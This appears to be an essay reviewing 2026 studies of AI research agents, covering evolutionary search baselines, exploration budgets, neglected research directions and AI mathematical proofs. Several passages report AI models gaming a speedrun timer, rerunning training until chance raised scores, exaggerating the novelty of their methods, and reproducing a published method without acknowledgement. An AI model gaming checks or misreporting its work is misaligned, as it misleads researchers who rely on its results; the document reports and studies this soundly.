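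These successes do not show how much the archive contributed, since the systems also had capable models, exact scores and large budgets. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tests two simpler methods. The first has a model write many programs from scratch and keeps the best. The second has the model write a batch, runs it, and shows the model some of the working programs before the next batch. Neither method needs islands or a grid. With equal budgets, at least one of the two methods matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system in every setting.

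*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that these baselines did not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, in any of the original domains, and reports that they did worse than those systems in the three domains it tested. Both accounts can be true, because picking the better of two simple methods after seeing the results favors the simple methods, and beating one complex system is easier than beating two. However, *Hill Sampling* also reports that its own simple method is competitive, so an elaborate archive may not be necessary.

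Changing the search space, the set of solutions a search can consider, made more difference than changing the search method. For example, a search for a good arrangement of points could look for the coordinates directly or for a program that generates them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* found that a better search space led to better results, which simple and complex systems were about equally able to find. An archive can only store solutions that the search space allows, so a person who poses the problem differently may expand what a search can find more than a better archive would.

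### One agent over ten weeks

A long run by a single agent shows how a selection rule can limit exploration. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had an agent design an image-recognition network under an unusual constraint that ruled out many familiar methods. Over about ten weeks, the agent ran roughly 100 experiments, each changing one thing, and kept only the changes that improved the network.

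One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Dozens of later experiments achieved little. Progress resumed after the researchers let the agent search the literature and change the network's code. These and other changes came at about the same time, so the run can't show which one helped.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's preference for small, safe changes to the keep-or-discard rule, which makes the search greedy. They attribute the rest to caution after bold ideas failed and to the influence of familiar papers. When they later asked for bolder ideas and gave five example directions, the agent tried versions of all five. This was only one run, but it suggests that a short list from a person can redirect an agent that has stopped finding improvements, much as assigned topics did in *IdeaTaste*.

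### Dividing the budget

A coordinator has to decide how many experiments to devote to new directions and how many to refining the best one. Agents left to make this decision may settle on an approach before exploring enough. They often did so in trial runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), so the researchers set a minimum time for early exploration. Even so, the paper reports that agents committed too quickly to unpromising approaches.

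Suppose a laboratory can afford 100 experiments. Each exploratory experiment reveals the quality of one direction, and quality follows a standard normal distribution. The laboratory then spends the remaining m experiments refining the best direction, which adds

gain from refining = 1 − 0.5^(m/20)

The first 20 refining experiments therefore add half a standard deviation, and the next 20 add a quarter. The table shows the expected final quality. In the last column, the agents sometimes repeat a direction because ten common directions account for 80% of their proposals, as in the earlier example of 100 directions.

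| Exploring | Refining | Final quality, all directions different | Final quality, some directions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 80 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 70 | 30 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The exact split matters little as long as the laboratory avoids the extremes. With 50 exploratory experiments, repeated directions lower the final quality by 0.4, which is more than the laboratory would lose by exploring only 20 different directions. Preventing repetition can therefore improve the final quality more than finding the best split. The example assumes that one experiment is enough to judge a direction. If results are noisy or the first implementation is often poor, each direction needs several experiments, so the laboratory can explore fewer directions.

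A coordinator can also let the results determine when to explore. Zou and colleagues built an agent called AdaptiveSearch that starts with greedy search and switches when

(best improvement now − best improvement 50 experiments ago) / 50 ≤ 0.0005

It switches after gaining no more than 0.025 over 50 experiments. It then explores up to three branches, one at a time, each starting from one of the best programs found. The first idea in each branch has to use a different mechanism from the others, so just changing a setting doesn't count.

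AdaptiveSearch had an average improvement of 0.208, compared with 0.193 for the best of the original six agents. It almost matched Autoresearch on dense tasks (0.345 against 0.349) and scored about twice as high on sparse ones (0.071 against 0.035). The overall lead is small given that each task had only three runs. AdaptiveSearch used measurements from the earlier 324 runs on the same tasks to decide when to push a branch further from the starting program, so it needs a test on new tasks.

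Waiting for 50 experiments would be too slow for a laboratory that can run only a few rounds. *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called BRED, in which a language model reads the record of past experiments after each round. It then chooses whether to start a new line from the original program, add a new mechanism to the best solution, refine that solution, or stop. Fixed rules limit its choices. If three attempts in a row to extend the best solution fail, the next extension becomes a new line. In the last 30% of rounds, the model can only refine or stop.

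In a ten-round forecasting task, BRED tried established designs for the first three rounds, and none beat the starting program's error of 0.438. In the fourth round, the model changed its goal to using relationships between the data series, and the error fell to 0.423. Three rounds of extensions lowered it to 0.417. About three quarters of the total improvement came from the change of direction.

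When the researchers hid the past results, BRED reached only 0.430. But hiding them also forced BRED to restart from the original program every round, so this result does not isolate the value of reading the record. When BRED saw only the previous round, it reached 0.424. A model may not be the best way to make these decisions. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which a simple statistical rule beat a language model at choosing between two options.

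A coordinator that waits for progress to stall before changing direction may still wait too long, because small improvements can continue while a better direction goes untested. Safdar and Saadeldin propose reserving every k-th experiment for a mechanism the agent has not tried. They also suggest developing several leading solutions in parallel, so a bold change does not have to beat the best overall solution immediately. They have not tested either proposal.

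If refining has begun to yield little, a laboratory loses little by reserving some experiments for untried mechanisms. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example reserves ten of its 50 refining experiments for this purpose. The expected quality from refining falls by only about 0.07 standard deviations. If each untried mechanism has a 5% chance of producing a major improvement, the ten experiments have a 40% chance of finding at least one. The laboratory may need to reserve a few more experiments to develop whatever they find.

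Before abandoning a reserved idea, the coordinator should check why it failed. In Juneja and colleagues' system, a model does this by reading the experiment's code and logs. In one illustration, an experiment scores only 0.10 because of too little training, so the system returns to it, and a new attempt from there reaches 0.55.

The coordinator also needs a reliable record of which mechanisms the agents have tried. An agent may propose one method and implement another, or describe a familiar method in new words. BRED addresses the first problem by having a model read each program after it runs and summarise its mechanism in at most twelve words. Comparing a reserved proposal with these summaries would catch many repeats before they run, but a person should occasionally check the summaries against the code.

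## Testing for directions the agents never propose

A record of the mechanisms agents have tried can't include the ones they never thought of, and diversity scores calculated from the agents' own proposals miss them too. For example, a hundred proposals spread evenly over ten directions have an effective number of directions of 10, whether the field contains ten promising directions or a thousand.

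A coordinator can at least estimate how much more the model itself has to offer. The Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists also use to judge how many species a survey has missed, relies on the directions that appear exactly once:

chance that the next proposal takes a new direction ≈ directions seen exactly once / number of proposals

In the earlier example, where ten of 100 directions receive 80% of a model's proposals, 100 proposals would include about 16 directions that appear exactly once, which gives an estimate of 16%. After 1,000 proposals the estimate falls to about 2%, and further sampling is hardly worthwhile. But both estimates would be the same if the field contained another hundred directions that the model almost never proposes, and finding those requires information from outside the population.

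### Combining, exploring and transforming

Shahhosseini and colleagues classify idea-generating systems using three kinds of creativity distinguished by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Combinatorial creativity joins existing ideas in a new way. Exploratory creativity searches a conceptual space, the set of ideas that a field's concepts and rules allow. Transformational creativity changes those concepts or rules, which makes possible ideas that the old space excluded.

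In the bee archive, detecting poisoning from hive weight and sound together was combination, and filling empty cells was exploration. Studying the routes of beekeepers' trucks instead of hives would transform the space, because the grid had no row or column for it. Any MAP-Elites grid is a small conceptual space, so a search that fills the grid is exploring, however well it does. Transforming the space would require a person or program to change the descriptors.

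Shahhosseini and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly combine or explore. They examined how each method works and did not test the ideas it produces, but some results from scored tasks fit their conclusion. None of the ideas in *Heuresis* earned the label "Original". Prime Intellect, an AI company, cut off its agents' internet access because it suspected that earlier agents had relied too much on existing proposals. Still, no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

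Whether an idea counts as a transformation depends on how one defines the original space. Non-Euclidean geometry dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. That transformed geometry for anyone who took the axiom for granted, but it is a single step in the space of all possible sets of axioms. It is therefore easier to test whether agents ever propose a particular direction than whether they can transform a field.

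### Unknown or not chosen

A neglected paradigm is a family of directions that frame a problem in the same way, that specialists have some reason to think are promising, and that agents hardly ever propose unaided. The definition requires some promise in order to exclude the many worthless directions that agents also omit.

Agents may neglect a paradigm because their model cannot conceive of it, or because the model knows it and chooses something else. Fulcrum, an AI research group, describes a case of the second kind in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. Its researchers asked three models to train an image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Claude Fable 5 cut the record from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds, not counting gains it made by gaming the timer. The improvement came from training on shrunken images at first and enlarging them later, a technique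 that was common in speed contests with larger images but absent from the public solutions to this one.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 both considered the technique, but neither tried it. In one run, Opus listed it as a possible improvement, then wrongly recalled that the fastest existing solutions already used something similar. A reader who saw only the experiments these two models ran might wrongly infer that they didn't know the technique.

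When agents never propose a particular direction, a coordinator can distinguish the possible causes by asking the model for a long list of directions, then giving agents the missing direction to work on.

| Does the model list it? | Can agents develop it? | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Agents prefer other directions | Reserve experiments for it |
| No | Yes | The model gives it a very low probability | Supply it as a seed |
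| Yes | No | The model knows the idea but lacks the skill to use it | Better tools or a stronger model |
| No | No | The model lacks the idea and the skill | Specialists or further training |

A direction's absence from the agents' lists can't prove that they are unable to conceive of it. If the direction never appears in 1,000 independent lists, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% per list, with 95% confidence.

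### Withholding a known advance

Researchers can test for missing directions by choosing an advance that people have already made but the model has not seen. They give agents the original problem without access to the answer and check whether the agents find it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, ran such a test with SDPO, a training method in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after correcting for slower training. Sol seems to have reached this result by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a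 better score, and both exaggerated how new their methods were.

The agents did poorly, but this result covers only one advance, and it measures performance gains rather than the directions the agents considered. An agent that thought of learning from mistakes but implemented it badly would look the same as one that never thought of it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* follows the agents' choices more closely. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took one research question from each of two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit and access to GPUs. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

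The reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents went wrong after that. Each began with its most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small or artificial data, then dropped it for a weaker one. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no solution of the kind it wanted could exist. The task required a paper, which may have encouraged that choice.

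The agents' opening hypotheses might have scored well on diversity. The human authors had started with similar ideas, so the directions the agents missed were the ones a researcher reaches after the first ideas fail. Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. However, a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, so the choice of model or control program doesn't seem to explain them.

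The Station's results point the other way. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, its agents rediscovered most of the withheld findings, and the three tasks show which kinds they missed:

| Research question | Findings rediscovered | What the agents tended to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing program form internal plans? | 75.8% | How it builds plans, and experiments that change them |
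| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | Ways to use the structure for prediction or generation |
| How do networks store information over time? | 41.9% | Why some networks forget abruptly |

On the last question, agents often tried to make the networks remember more, which is easier to measure, instead of explaining how they forget. The paper calls this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is best.

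The paper behind the first question appeared at a 2025 conference, so the models may have seen it in training. But other systems using the same models rediscovered at most 19.2% of its findings, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the Station's score. The comparison also suggests that a model that misses an advance in one system may find it in another, so a failed test of this kind doesn't show that the model is incapable of the advance.

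The researchers also gave the agents a large head start by providing the papers' own questions. Someone who asks whether a model's outputs have a simple underlying structure has already had the central idea. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) has the same limitation, because it gives agents the question from a published study and tests whether they can rediscover the study's main finding.

Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, also withheld the question, giving models only the earlier works that a paper cites. They asked for five hypotheses and had other models judge whether each matched the paper's idea. Across 643 papers in six fields, between 3.4% and 15.0% of a single model's hypotheses matched, depending on the model and field. A pipeline in which four models reviewed one another's hypotheses and a tournament chose the best five reached 22.9% to 41.6%. On papers that appeared after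 every model's training data ended, it still averaged 31.1%.

Better selection could account for this gain without any new directions. The four models start with 20 hypotheses, and at the best single model's rate of about 15%, three of those would already match. The pipeline's average of 36.0% is fewer than two matches in five. Its success therefore fits the image-recognition case, in which models had a good idea and failed to pick it. The task is also easier than it looks, because authors choose most of their references after settling on an idea, and a list that includes two unrelated topics is a strong hint to connect them.

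Anyone running such a test should withhold several advances, because agents could miss a single one by chance. If agents miss all of 20 independent advances, their true success rate is probably below 14%. About half the advances should be conventional ones of similar difficulty. Agents that miss both kinds have a general problem with research, while agents that find only the conventional ones are probably neglecting some directions. But the test can reveal only directions that people have already taken.

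### Comparing agents with a map drawn by people

Another way to find gaps is to sort the agents' proposals and human work into the same set of categories devised by people. Bao and colleagues' comparison with scientists' own hypotheses revealed the shortage of null hypotheses in this way. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan apply the method on a larger scale, to 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. They identified four to eight earlier works that probably inspired each paper, then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and had each model propose an idea of its own.

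The researchers drew up seven reasons for doing a study, such as a missing explanation or a risk of failure, and seven kinds of method, such as formal derivation or building a tool. They based the categories on guidance from American research funders and refined them on 150 papers. GPT-5.4-mini then labelled every idea, and its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers. The effective numbers in the table come from the paper's entropies.

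| Measure | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas motivated by a need to connect separate work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Ideas whose main method is synthesis | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Effective number of reasons, out of 7 | 6.1 | 2.9 to 4.4 |
| Effective number of methods, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.1 to 5.5 |

In Boden's terms, the models lean heavily towards combination. When the researchers summarised each idea by its main verb, "integrate" described 34.2% of ideas from two of the models but 2.35% of human ideas. Human papers more often changed one specific thing. "Replace" described 9.13% of human ideas and 0.92% of the models' ideas. "Decouple", meaning separating things that earlier work treated together, described 2.33% of human ideas and 0.21% of the models' ideas.

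The models can make these moves but rarely do. At those rates, a hundred independent proposals would have a 60% chance of including a "replace" idea and a 19% chance of including a "decouple" idea. With a thousand proposals, the chance of a "decouple" idea would rise to 88%. Proposals to replace a particular component in a particular field would be much rarer, but the study doesn't show how rare.

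The prompt asked models to find gaps across several related papers, which may itself have encouraged them to connect those papers. But Chen, Zhao and Cohan found the same preference with other wordings. Summaries of the full papers didn't reduce it either, and letting Qwen3-8B reason before it answered raised its share of connecting ideas from 49.7% to 71.1%. The comparison with humans is also uncertain, because a model extracted the human ideas from finished papers. Researchers may have begun with a vague plan to connect two fields and ended with a narrow fix that worked, so some of the gap could come from comparing the models' first ideas with the humans' tested ones.

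A map is more useful when it separates the parts of an idea. In *IdeaTaste*, agents matched a human paper's problem and motivation far more often than its approach or research plan. A coordinator who assigned only topics would therefore not address the larger gap, which is in approaches and plans.

The people who draw the map should do so before they read any of the agents' proposals. Two specialists who work separately can also estimate how complete their lists are. If one lists 40 directions, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists, then

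estimated number of directions = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 directions, so about ten are probably missing from both. This estimate assumes that the two people's omissions are unrelated. Specialists in one field tend to overlook the same things, so the number missing is likely to be higher. Inviting someone from another field would therefore help more than adding a third person from the same field.

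Agents may avoid a direction because it is bad, so a gap on the map isn't always a fault. They may also propose good directions that aren't on the map, although reviewers in *IdeaTaste* gave somewhat lower ratings to proposals without a human counterpart.

### Handing agents a neglected direction

Researchers can assign agents a direction they haven't chosen to find out whether the agents lack the ability to pursue it or just don't choose it. Epoch AI came close to running this test. While it was preparing its results, AI companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The researchers also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper. According to Owen and Bye, none of these attempts matched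 the original result.

Models that had the idea also fell short, so missing ideas can't fully explain the poor results of Sol and Fable 5. Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that people had already shown to work, so an agent could easily drop an unfamiliar one before testing it properly. The Station reduces this risk by making each agent commit to its own direction for a fixed period, with exceptions only for obstacles such as missing software. A similar commitment would make sense for an assigned direction.

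SDPO is only one training method, and nobody has shown that agents neglect the whole approach behind it. A fuller test would give agents equal budgets to work on two directions of similar difficulty: a familiar one, and one from the human map that they rarely propose. Suppose they reach 60% of a specialist's result on the familiar direction. If they reach 55% on the neglected one, they can do the work, and the main problem is that they don't choose it. If they reach only 10%, assigning more agents to it would waste most of the budget.

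The researchers should also try descriptions of several lengths and record the shortest one that works. Agents might fail with a one-sentence description but succeed with a page, which would suggest that they hadn't known how to start on the problem.

### The 2026 proofs in mathematics

Results in mathematics make it hard to argue that language models can only recombine familiar ideas. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new.

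The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". People contributed less to a new algorithm for finding the minimum-weight way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes the researchers as writing that AI had entirely generated the main ideas.

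These successes are part of a wider pattern. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The post finds no evidence that AI is mainly good at searching for counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

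When a famous problem has stayed open for decades, experts have usually tried the obvious approaches, which are also the ones a model is most likely to suggest first. A model that solves the problem has to go beyond them. The proofs therefore show that search can take models far from their usual suggestions, at least where a computer or an expert can check the steps. They also weaken any general conclusion from the tests with withheld advances, because one system was able to invent a new construction for the Unique Games Conjecture even though other models failed to match SDPO.

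### Solving a problem and choosing one

People had already posed these problems and argued for their importance. The LessWrong post ranked problems by how often papers mention them, so its list contains the least neglected problems in mathematics. It is also clear what would count as success on them, but an agent choosing its own problem has to judge whether the answer would matter, usually without a score or proof checker.

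Evidence suggests that agents make this choice less well. Free agents in *IdeaTaste* concentrated on a few subjects. The Station's agents spent considerable effort on questions researchers found uninteresting, even though they could solve many of the questions people gave them. Neither study used the systems that produced the mathematical proofs, so those systems might choose better.

Solving problems and choosing them also overlap. A long proof depends on intermediate claims and definitions that nobody asked for, and its writer must decide which are worth pursuing. A model that does this well has some skill in posing problems. But it can judge an intermediate claim by whether it helps with the proof, whereas a neglected field has no such goal to work back from. Another possible reason agents rarely take up neglected problems is that the people who run them ask for famous ones.

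Researchers could test this by withholding questions instead of answers. They would pick fruitful questions that first appeared after a model's training data ended, give agents only the field's earlier literature, and ask which problems deserve attention. References from the later papers should stay out of the collection, since they would give the questions away. Mathematics suits this test because agents could solve the problems they pose and have a computer check the proofs, leaving experts to judge only whether the results are interesting. However, a question can take years to show its value, so a test with recent models can use only questions that proved fruitful quickly. Those may be the ones that agents are least likely to neglect.
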